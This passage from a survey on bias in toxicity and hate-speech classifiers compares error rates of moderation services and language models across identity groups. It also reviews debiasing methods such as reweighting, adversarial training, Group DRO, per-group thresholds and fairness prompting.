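| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

Every service missed more abuse in ToxiGen and SBIC than in the two explicit datasets. Perspective missed 21% of the abuse in Civil Comments and 75% in ToxiGen. Google's service missed very little in Civil Comments, but only because it flagged so many comments, including 58% of the harmless ones. In ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless.

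The ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's service contain a mistake. Half the statements were toxic, so the two error rates imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier audit of four of the services, gives the same accuracy with rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit either. Rates of 3.3% and 56% would fit, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, and OpenAI's service probably missed more than half of the abuse.

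The two audits share most of their figures for ToxiGen and Civil Comments, so they are not independent evidence. The earlier audit also used MegaSpeech, a dataset that includes machine-written hate speech. On MegaSpeech, the false positive and false negative rates were 10.4% and 43.9% for Amazon, 41.3% and 12.0% for Google, 16.9% and 41.9% for Microsoft, and 8.4% and 37.3% for OpenAI. According to the 2024 paper, Amazon may have trained its service on the Civil Comments data, which would make its low error rates on that dataset misleading.

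Two of the researchers on the 2025 audit read 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain to find out why the services missed abuse, using a method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered the score. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar word for the target group. Another 4% to 9% contained positive words, such as "lucky" or "brave", that had lowered the score. The researchers judged 7% to 12% of the supposed misses not hateful, so the services miss somewhat less abuse than the labels indicate.

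The reliance on identity words that causes false positives therefore also causes false negatives, but it affects groups differently. The services tended to wrongly flag harmless content about Black and LGBTQ+ people, and to miss abuse of disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few examples of abuse against these last three groups.

*Lost in Moderation* found some of its best results for women, but it measured them with pinned AUC, which combines both kinds of error and has the weaknesses described earlier. The comments about each group also differed, so some groups may have had comments that were easier to classify. On ToxiGen, however, OpenAI's score was lower for women than for any other group.

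The researchers left combined groups to future work, although they came close to measuring them in one identity-swap test, which compared scores after replacing "Latina" with "white woman" and "Latino" with "white man". Separate results for the two pairs would have shown whether the difference in scores between Latinx and white people depended on gender, but the researchers merged them into one Latinx result.

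### The same sentence about seven groups

HateCheck makes comments about different groups comparable by inserting each group into the same sentences. It has 421 templates that work for all seven of its groups, including 325 hateful templates and 96 that are not hateful. The table shows the share of these sentences that four models classified correctly in the original tests. The two BERT models were trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets.

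| Target | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

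These figures mix hateful and harmless sentences, but the gap for women in the Davidson model is too large to come from errors on harmless sentences alone. The model classified 147 sentences about women correctly, so it missed at least 55% of the 325 hateful ones. For every other group, the same reasoning shows that it missed at most 40%.

The training labels are a likely explanation. The Davidson coders tended to label sexist words offensive rather than hateful, and Röttger and colleagues merged "offensive" into "non-hateful" before training. The model would therefore have learned to classify much sexist abuse as non-hateful. Perspective, which was trained on other data, treated the seven groups almost equally.

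In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) repeated the test with four large language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full suite, so all four would pass by the usual standard.

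To isolate the effect of the group named, the researchers calculated an excess error for each one:

excess error of group g = average over templates of [e(g) − average e of the other six groups]

Here e is 1 if the model misclassifies that group's version of the template and 0 otherwise. If the model misclassifies only the version about women, that template adds 1 to the total for women and subtracts one sixth from the total for each other group. The average over the hateful templates is a group's excess false negative rate, and the average over the harmless ones is its excess false positive rate.

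| Model | Excess false negative rate for women | 95% interval | Hateful templates where the group changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 8.3 points | 5.4 to 11.2 | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek | 4.4 points | 2.3 to 6.6 | 6.2% |
| GLM | 1.6 points | 0.4 to 3.1 | 2.2% |
| MiniMax | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.9% |

According to the published counts, Hy4 missed roughly 9% of the hateful sentences about women and roughly 1% of the same sentences about other groups. It also missed more sentences about immigrants, with an excess false negative rate of 2.9 points. No other group had an excess clearly above zero in any model.

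High overall accuracy hid these gaps because women are only one of the seven groups. If Hy4 had missed no more sentences about women than about other groups, its false negative rate on these templates would have fallen by only about 1.2 points (8.3 ÷ 7). But a platform that used Hy4 to compare how much hatred different groups receive would underestimate the amount aimed at women.

### Group hatred read as a personal quarrel

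The models' stated reasons suggest that they missed abuse aimed at women because they treated it as personal emotion. Hy4 described disdain for "these women" as strong personal dislike, but described the same disdain for "these trans people" as hate speech against a protected group. GLM classified a threat to murder "that woman" as an exaggerated expression of frustration, but the same threat against "that trans person" as hateful.

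Wang and Song searched for this contrast in every hateful template for which a model had missed the version about women but caught another group's version. They counted a contrast if the model explained the miss by denying that the sentence targeted a group, or by calling the sentence personal, but mentioned protected status when explaining at least one correct answer. They found the contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. MiniMax had only two such misses, and neither showed the contrast.

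Some contrast is expected, because an explanation for labelling a sentence as not hateful has to fit that label. Wang and Song also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Their search for set phrases may slightly favour their conclusion too, because one of its patterns for a personal attack includes "toward a woman" but has no equivalent for a trans person or a Muslim.

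Some of the misses may be reasonable, because "woman" is an everyday way to refer to someone, and a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. People seldom call someone "that trans person" unless they think being trans matters. But this doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed the statement that women are "just so sickening", which can't be about an individual. The models also weren't consistently lenient towards personal abuse, since all four wrongly flagged 24 sentences that attacked individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as non-hateful.

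The researchers then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The gap for women was still 6.7 points for Hy4, 2.6 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for GLM. It shrank by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, which could be due to chance, but a real improvement of up to about 4 points is also possible. DeepSeek still wrote that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group.

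The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting abuse aimed at immigrants. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess false negative rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that the list of protected groups did not include immigrants. Since the definition did influence Hy4 here, it is less likely that it failed to help women because the model ignored it.

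These results come from short, artificial sentences and four models from Chinese companies, which may not represent other models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compared eight language models on hate speech against different groups, and each had its lowest AUC for either women or Black people. The average AUC was 0.57 for women, 0.58 for Black people and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people. But the scores for Muslims and white people were within 0.02 of the lowest, so the order of the bottom four groups means little.

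### Reclaimed slurs and false positives

Holding the wording fixed affected false positives differently, removing about half or more of the gap between Black people and other groups. Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. On the 96 harmless templates that all groups share, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

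Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. GLM wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 harmless sentences with a reclaimed anti-Black slur (about 42%), and these made up most of its 13 false positives for Black people. The other five errors are too few to conclude much about the remaining gap.

Wang and Song conclude that this disparity reflects the benchmark's composition, and that the model is flagging the way some groups talk among themselves. That explains where the harm arises but doesn't reduce it. Holding the wording constant is the right way to test whether the word "Black" causes the error by itself, but not to find out whose comments are removed, because groups differ in the words they use.

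The earlier figures on how often the slur appears in Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If every use were harmless and a classifier flagged 42% of them, it would wrongly flag about 0.9% of all Black-aligned tweets because of the slur alone, compared with 0.06% of white-aligned tweets. The rate would be about 15 times as high for Black-aligned tweets, even though the classifier treated the word the same whoever wrote it.

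The same applies to combined groups. If Black men use the word more than Black women do, the false positives will fall mainly on Black men, and an identity-swap test will not reveal the difference. HateCheck's 10.4% doesn't measure the size of the effect in practice either, because that figure depends on how many slur sentences the designers chose to write.

### Abuse aimed at Black women

All seven HateCheck groups are single identities, so these results don't show how often a model misses hatred of Black women. The gap for women might carry over to them, or the word "Black" might help the model detect an attack on a protected group, in which case it would miss less. Röttger and colleagues recommended adding combined identities after people who work against online hate raised the omission in interviews. One of them, a Black woman, described the abuse she receives as "racialised and gendered".

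Classifiers that look for racism and sexism separately can miss abuse that combines them. Suppose a site runs one classifier for each and flags anything above 0.7. A tweet that plays on the stereotype of the angry Black woman might score 0.5 on both and pass. But if the two scores were independent probabilities, there would be a 75% chance that the tweet was racist, sexist or both (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). In *Intersectionality and the problems of using artificial intelligence*, Thakur (2025) makes the broader criticism that platforms assess users by different identities without acknowledging how these combine.

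The term for hatred of this kind is misogynoir, which the scholar Moya Bailey coined in 2008 for the anti-Black misogyny that Black women experience. Kwarteng, Coppolino Perfumi and colleagues (2022), in *Misogynoir*, tested whether existing tools could detect it. They collected tweets about four Black women who had spoken publicly about their treatment in the technology industry, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The researchers labelled 162 of the tweets as misogynoir and 2,976 as supportive, and sorted the hostile ones into types:

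- racial gaslighting, which denies that race played any part in what happened
- tone policing, which attacks how a woman complains instead of what she says
- defensiveness, which treats her complaint as an attack
- white centring, which judges her experience by white people's values

They ran the tweets through Perspective and HateSonar with a threshold of 0.5. HateSonar is an open-source classifier trained on the Davidson tweets. The percentages below come from the published counts.

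| Tweets | Number | Flagged by HateSonar | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misogynoir | 162 | 19% | 33% |
| Racial gaslighting | 53 | 17% | 51% |
| Tone policing | 22 | 32% | 41% |
| Defensiveness | 9 | 11% | 33% |
| White centring | 16 | 19% | 19% |
| Other misogynoir | 62 | 16% | 18% |
| Support: sharing one's own experience | 112 | 14% | 29% |
| Support: thanks | 861 | 6% | 10% |
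| Support: other | 2,003 | 9% | 18% |

The false negative rate was 81% for HateSonar and 67% for Perspective. Perspective flagged people who described their own experiences of discrimination almost as often as it flagged misogynoir. Of the 533 tweets it flagged, 480 were supportive. Kwarteng and colleagues found that the tools reacted mainly to swear words and words such as "racist" and "white". Perspective gave a score of 0.95 to a tweet that used a swear word to object to the angry Black woman stereotype, while a tweet telling one of the women that she had been fired and should get over it passed as harmless.

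That last tweet also shows why the miss rates are hard to interpret. It mentions neither race nor gender, and the researchers could recognise it as misogynoir only because they knew whom it addressed. They followed links to read the surrounding conversation, while the classifiers received only a single tweet. Some of the tweets may also fall outside Perspective's definition of toxic or HateSonar's definition of hateful, so a tool built for a narrower purpose may have worked as intended even when the researchers counted a miss.

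The study examines a combined group but can't show an interaction between race and gender, because it has no matching tweets about white women or Black men. Kwarteng and colleagues argue that Black women face obstacles that neither of those groups faces. That may well be true of the abuse, but it doesn't establish that classifiers miss more of it. They might do just as badly on dismissive replies to a white woman who complains of sexism.

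*An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) tested Perspective on a larger dataset, one million tweets sent to legislators of different races and genders in all 50 American states in January 2021. Perspective was better at predicting toxicity towards men than towards women, while the results by race were mixed. The paper's summary reports race and gender separately and does not distinguish missed abuse from false alarms. If each group had enough legislators, such data could be used to compare miss rates for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, a comparison the misogynoir study lacks.

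## What reduces the gaps, and at what cost

Developers can try to narrow an error gap by changing a classifier's training data, its training goal, its internal representation of each comment, its flagging threshold or, for a language model, the prompt. Most trials of these repairs cover dialect, race or gender alone. The main trials on combined groups all use one collection of tweets released by Xiaolei Huang and colleagues in 2020. No repair can equalise every error rate when the groups' base rates differ.

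### Changing the training data

Jigsaw and Twitter added harmless comments that contained identity words. Balanced training instead changes how much each existing comment counts. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) give each comment this weight:

weight = all comments with this label / (number of groups × this group's comments with this label)

Suppose the training data contain 9,000 harmless comments in SAE and 1,000 in AAE. Each SAE comment gets a weight of 0.56 and each AAE comment a weight of 5, so the two dialects have equal influence on what the model learns about harmless comments. To balance four combined groups, a developer would divide the total number of comments by four instead of two, then divide the result by the number of comments in each group to get that group's weight.

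Han and colleagues tested this on occupation and sentiment classification, not toxicity. When a model predicted people's occupations from short biographies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 16.0 to 9.7 points, and accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.4%. Also giving every occupation equal weight reduced the gap to 7.4 points, but accuracy dropped to 74.7%. Reducing the gap doesn't always lower accuracy. When a model judged the sentiment of AAE and SAE tweets, the gap fell from 31.0 to 21.5 points and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.0%.

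Balancing leaves biased labels in place, as the balanced sample of Maronikolakis and colleagues showed. It also gives great weight to a few comments when a group is small. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, try to create more examples for small combined groups. Their tweets include 14,171 by men but only 3,277 by African American men under 45. For that group, the method works as follows:

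1. BERT converts every tweet into a list of numbers.
2. The method draws one tweet each from African American men, men under 45 and African Americans under 45, all with the same label.
3. It blends the three lists into a new artificial example.
4. It adjusts the blending until the artificial examples resemble real ones from the small group and from the three larger groups.
5. A classifier trains on real and artificial examples, with equal numbers from each group.

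The researchers report better fairness for combined groups, measured by false positive rates, with a small loss of accuracy. But the artificial examples keep the original labels, including any mistakes. Blending in other people's tweets may also dilute whatever is distinctive about those of young African American men. The group may be broader than its name suggests, since other researchers describe the race categories in this collection as "white" and "other".

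### Separate attributes or combinations

*Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, by Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), compares debiasing methods that treat attributes separately with methods that treat their combinations. The researchers used about 23,000 tweets for training and 5,000 for testing, each labelled as hate speech or not. The data also included each tweet author's gender, age (above the median or not), location (in the United States or not) and race (white or other). These attributes give 16 full combinations, or 80 groups counting broader ones such as women or white men.

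One of the repairs changes the training goal. The model minimises its errors under a constraint on every group:

|group's true positive rate − overall true positive rate| ≤ limit

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the model to reduce the sum of its errors and a penalty for each broken constraint. The second raises the penalties for groups still outside the limit.

The other repair, iterative nullspace projection, changes the model's internal representation of a tweet. It trains a simple classifier to predict the author's attributes from that representation, then removes the direction the classifier relied on. It repeats these steps because some information about the attributes usually remains, then trains the hate speech classifier on what is left. With 80 groups, removing every direction in each round ruined performance after four rounds, so the researchers removed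 only the main one.

They applied both repairs to separate attributes, to the 16 full combinations and to all 80 groups. For each version they chose the fairest model that lost no more than 5% of its performance on development data. The table gives the results on the test tweets. A deviation is the difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, measured across all 80 groups.

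| Repair | Groups used in training | F1 score | Largest deviation | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.806 | 33.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Projection | Separate attributes | 0.763 | 33.3 | 7.9 |
| Projection | 16 combinations | 0.785 | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Projection | All 80 groups | 0.778 | 45.3 | 8.6 |
| Constraint | Separate attributes | 0.777 | 23.0 | 4.8 |
| Constraint | 16 combinations | 0.772 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
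| Constraint | All 80 groups | 0.759 | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Constraining attributes separately gave the smallest average deviation from the overall rate, but constraining all 80 groups reduced the largest deviation far more, from 33.8 to 13.5 points. It also lowered the F1 score by 4.7 points.

Accepting a 10% loss of performance did not reduce the largest deviations much further. With all 80 groups constrained, the largest deviation was 15.0 points and the F1 score was 0.715. With separate attributes constrained instead, the average deviation fell to 3.1 points, but the largest rose to 27.4. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the second model and leave some group much worse or better served than the rest.

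Subramanian and colleagues measured missed hate speech but not false positives, so their models may have narrowed the gaps partly by flagging more harmless tweets. They don't identify the groups with the largest deviations, and none of their groups consists only of Black men. The largest of the 80 deviations probably also overstates the true one, as explained earlier.

### The wider comparison

Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, tested ways to reduce bias on ten tasks, including hate speech detection with 83,078 tweets from the same collection. They note that the gender, race and age of the people who wrote these tweets were inferred. To reduce bias in BERT and RoBERTa, they retrained the models to separate gendered words from words linked to stereotypes.

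| Attributes combined | Largest deviation before the repair | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4 points | 4 points |
| Two attributes | 11 points | 11 points |
| Three attributes | 17 points | 17 points |

The figures are the same for both models. F1 scores also stayed at about 0.94 for BERT and 0.95 for RoBERTa, so the repair had almost no effect on either overall performance or the gaps. As explained earlier, the growth from 4 to 17 points does not by itself show an interaction.

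This was a hard test for the repair, which targets only gender and changes how a model represents words such as "woman". The groups consist of tweets by women, and few of those tweets may mention gender. The results are good evidence against relying on a general gender repair to fix gaps between combined groups of authors, but weaker evidence about methods that train on those groups directly. Lalor and colleagues also tested an older model based on word vectors. Its deviations were smaller, from 1 to 7 points, but its F1 score was only 0.76.

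### Hiding dialect from the model

A model can't treat AAE differently if its representation contains no trace of dialect. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried to remove that trace with an adversary, a second classifier that guesses a tweet's dialect from the main model's representation. The experiments date from 2020, though the report reappeared online in January 2025.

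In the alternating method, the adversary first learns to predict the dialect. The main model then learns to classify hate speech while keeping the adversary's predictions as close as possible to 50:50. These two steps repeat for ten rounds. In the other method, gradient negation, both models learn at once, and the main model receives the adversary's corrections with their signs reversed.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on Founta tweets, with equal numbers in AAE and white-aligned English. One training set kept each dialect's original mix of labels, so more of the AAE tweets were labelled abusive. The other had the same mix of labels in both dialects. The table shows the share of tweets that the model wrongly classified as abusive.

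| Training labels | Method | AAE | White-aligned | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | None | 8.9% | 4.5% | 4.4 points | 80.1% |
| Original mix | Alternating | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 points | 81.4% |
| Original mix | Gradient negation | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.5 points | 80.8% |
| Same mix | None | 10.7% | 4.9% | 5.8 points | 77.7% |
| Same mix | Alternating | 8.6% | 4.7% | 3.9 points | 77.0% |
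| Same mix | Gradient negation | 8.6% | 5.9% | 2.7 points | 74.9% |

Both methods reduced the gap when the labels in the training data were matched, but neither did with the original mix of labels. Matching by itself widened the gap.

The benefit to people who write in AAE was small. Compared with the unrepaired model in the first row, gradient negation with matched labels reduced the gap by 1.7 points, but 1.4 of those came from more false positives for white-aligned tweets. The share of AAE tweets wrongly labelled hateful rose from 2.7% to 3.4%, and overall accuracy fell by about 5 points. When Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one category, as a site that removes both would do, the methods did not reduce the disparity. They compared only dialects, so the effects on men and women who write in AAE are unknown.

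### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-served group gets worse, an effect called levelling down. Suppose a developer chooses between these invented classifiers:

| Classifier | Harmless comments by Black men wrongly flagged | By white women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Repair A | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Repair B | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Repair A leaves the smallest gap but doesn't help anyone. Repair B halves the false positives for Black men and harms neither group, but a developer who considered only the gap would reject it.

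Measures based on ratios have the same weakness. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, compare two models. The first has true positive rates of 50% for its worst-served group and 60% for its best-served group, and the second has rates of 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but the first has a lower (fairer) differential fairness score (ε), 0.18 against 0.38. Levelling down is also easy to miss when there are many combined groups, because the worst- and best-served ones contribute little to overall accuracy.

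The researchers tested four debiasing methods on the same collection of tweets, with groups defined by age, race, gender and country. Besides projection and adversarial training, they tried FairGrad, which changes the groups' weights during training, and Fair MixUp, which trains on blends of examples from different groups. The table shows averages over five runs. Its two halves come from separate experiments, one aimed at missed hate speech and the other at false positives.

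| Repair | False negative rate, worst / best group | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate, worst / best group | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% / 4% | 0.79 | 47% / 18% | 0.81 |
| Adversary | 19% / 3% | 0.76 | 46% / 18% | 0.80 |
| FairGrad | 22% / 5% | 0.76 | 51% / 19% | 0.79 |
| Projection | 62% / 27% | 0.67 | 38% / 18% | 0.67 |
| Fair MixUp | 16% / 2% | 0.76 | 49% / 18% | 0.81 |

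No repair clearly helped the group with the most false positives without major drawbacks. Projection reduced that group's false positive rate from 47% to 38% on average, but its results varied greatly between runs and balanced accuracy fell by 14 points. FairGrad slightly worsened results for both the worst and best groups.

Fair MixUp reduced missed hate speech for both extreme groups, but balanced accuracy, which reflects both kinds of error, fell by 3 points, so the model probably wrongly flagged more harmless tweets. Repairs also tended to help less as the researchers combined more attributes. In an experiment with photographs, the best repair improved the worst group's result by 26 points with one attribute but by only 3 with four.

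Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that adds the worst group's error rate to a ratio, the best group's error rate divided by the worst group's. Lower scores are supposed to mean a fairer model, but the ratio is 1 when the groups are equal and falls as they diverge, so the measure can reward a wider gap. The published scores follow this formula, so the plain error rates for the worst and best groups are more useful.

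*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues from philosophy and equality law that levelling down is an unsatisfactory way to achieve fairness. It attributes the practice to mathematical convenience, but acknowledges that helping the worst-off group may require new data and is not always possible. For toxicity classifiers, that could mean new labels from annotators who know the group's dialect, which cost more than changing a formula. Levelling down is perhaps defensible when it catches more abuse by a group the classifier had treated too leniently, but wrongly flagging more of that group's harmless comments has no such benefit.

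### Reweighting, thresholds and human review

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) examines the side effects of reducing the gaps further than most studies do. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 news comments from Civil Comments in three ways: normally, with more weight for rare groups, and with Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group the model currently performs worst on. The groups are comments that mention an identity, and the background is comments that mention none.

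| Comments mentioning Black people | Normal training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| Error rate above background | 16.7 points | 22.8 points | 14.7 points |
| Calibration error above background | 8.5 points | 23.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Calibration error of the background itself | 1.0 points | 2.5 points | 11.8 points |

Both repairs improved the BPSN AUC, the measure for harmless comments that score too high. But reweighting almost tripled the extra calibration error, so a score of 0.8 was much less reliable for these comments than for others. Group DRO nearly removed that difference by making the scores unreliable for everyone, which is another case of levelling down. The test included only 146 comments about Black people, so the 6-point rise in the error gap under reweighting corresponds to about nine comments.

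Other measures also got worse. For comments that mention women, reweighting reduced the BNSP AUC from 0.954 to 0.852, which makes missed abuse more likely. Among harmless comments that mention white people, the normal model scored none above 0.99, but the reweighted model scored 3.8% above that level and the Group DRO model 3.3%. A site that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.99 would therefore have wrongly removed some of these comments with either method, but none with the normal model. Surana concludes that these methods reshape disparities without eliminating them.

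He also tried a separate threshold for each identity. For the normal model, this reduced the error gap for comments about white people only slightly, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and widened the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. A threshold can correct scores that are all slightly too high, but not easily a model that scores most harmless comments near zero and a few near one.

A classifier can abstain on the comments it is least certain about and leave them to human reviewers. When the normal model abstained on 30% of comments, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gap for comments about women almost disappeared, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points, because the model made many of those errors with high confidence. The Group DRO model's error rate rose as it abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was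 right. Human review is also expensive. At Perspective's peak volume, 30% would have been 150 million comments a day.

The study has no results for combined groups. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentions, so a comment about Black women would count towards only one identity. But the published group sizes add up to 20,644, more than the 20,000 test comments, so some comments may appear in several groups.

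### Asking a language model for equal scores

A prompt can be changed without retraining the model. General instructions may not be enough, since adding a definition of hate speech did not close the gap for women in the test by Wang and Song. FairToT, a method that Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) present in *When to Invoke*, instead asks the model directly for similar scores:

1. It replaces the group in a sentence with several others and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate speech.
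2. It combines two measures of how much the scores vary, one between groups in that sentence and one between sentences for each group.
3. If the result reaches 0.35, it asks again. The new prompt tells the model to ignore which group the sentence names and keep the scores within 0.02 of each other.

With GPT-3.5 on one dataset, the variance between groups fell from about 0.11 to 0.0001. Results were similar for other datasets and for Llama 3.1. But the prompt also tells the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in a repeating pattern. That pattern has a variance of 0.000067, and most published results are very close to that number, so they mainly show that the models followed the instruction.

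Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy. All their test sentences were supposed to be implicit hate speech, so a model that scored every version 0.05 would have appeared perfectly fair while missing all the abuse. FairToT's trigger is also questionable. In the paper's own example, a sentence scores 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.82 when it names immigrants and 0.69 when it names white people. By the published formula, its risk would be only about 0.13, even with the highest average variation between sentences that the paper reports, so FairToT would leave it unchanged.

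The examples name single groups, and the results don't report any combination of groups separately. The method could in principle compare "Black women" with "white men", but it can't correct a gap between dialects, because replacing a group's name doesn't change how the author writes.

### Using race or gender at decision time

Projection, adversarial training, constraints and reweighting require authors' group labels only during training. Other methods require them for every new comment. Han and colleagues tested a model with a shared component and a separate one for each group, and gave it each tweet's dialect (AAE or SAE). Without balanced training, this model widened the gap in their sentiment task from 31.0 to 65.2 points. With balanced training, it narrowed the gap from 21.5 to 13.8. Group information can help, but it can also let a model rely on group differences in its training data.

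The simplest way to use the information is to set a separate threshold for each combined group. Morina and colleagues' method adjusts thresholds and flips some decisions at random. Random flips can make the classifier miss many more toxic comments. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments by Black men but wrongly flags 20% of their harmless ones. Cancelling four in five flags at random would reduce the false positive rate to 4%, but the classifier would catch only 16% of the toxic comments. Raising the threshold should do less damage, because it cancels the flags with the lowest scores first.

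Either way, the site must know which users are Black men, and most users have not said. If the site inferred race and gender with the accuracy assumed earlier, only about 62% of the people it treated as Black men would be Black men. Black men who write in SAE would often not get the more lenient threshold, and abusive users could get it by imitating AAE. The site would also need enough labelled comments for each combined group to set that group's threshold reliably.

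The law is another obstacle. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not give gender the same protection, so a threshold for Black men would face stricter rules than one for men. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. This shows that adjusting a score by group can be illegal even when the aim is to reduce a disparity, though the ban does not cover comment moderation.

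Gohar and Cheng describe methods that avoid using protected attributes, partly because of privacy laws. These methods use other features that correlate with race or gender to find groups of examples on which a model does badly, then train it to do better on the worst of them. For tweets, those features could include dialect. An auditor would still need to know the tweet writers' race and gender to check whether the method had reduced false positives for Black men.
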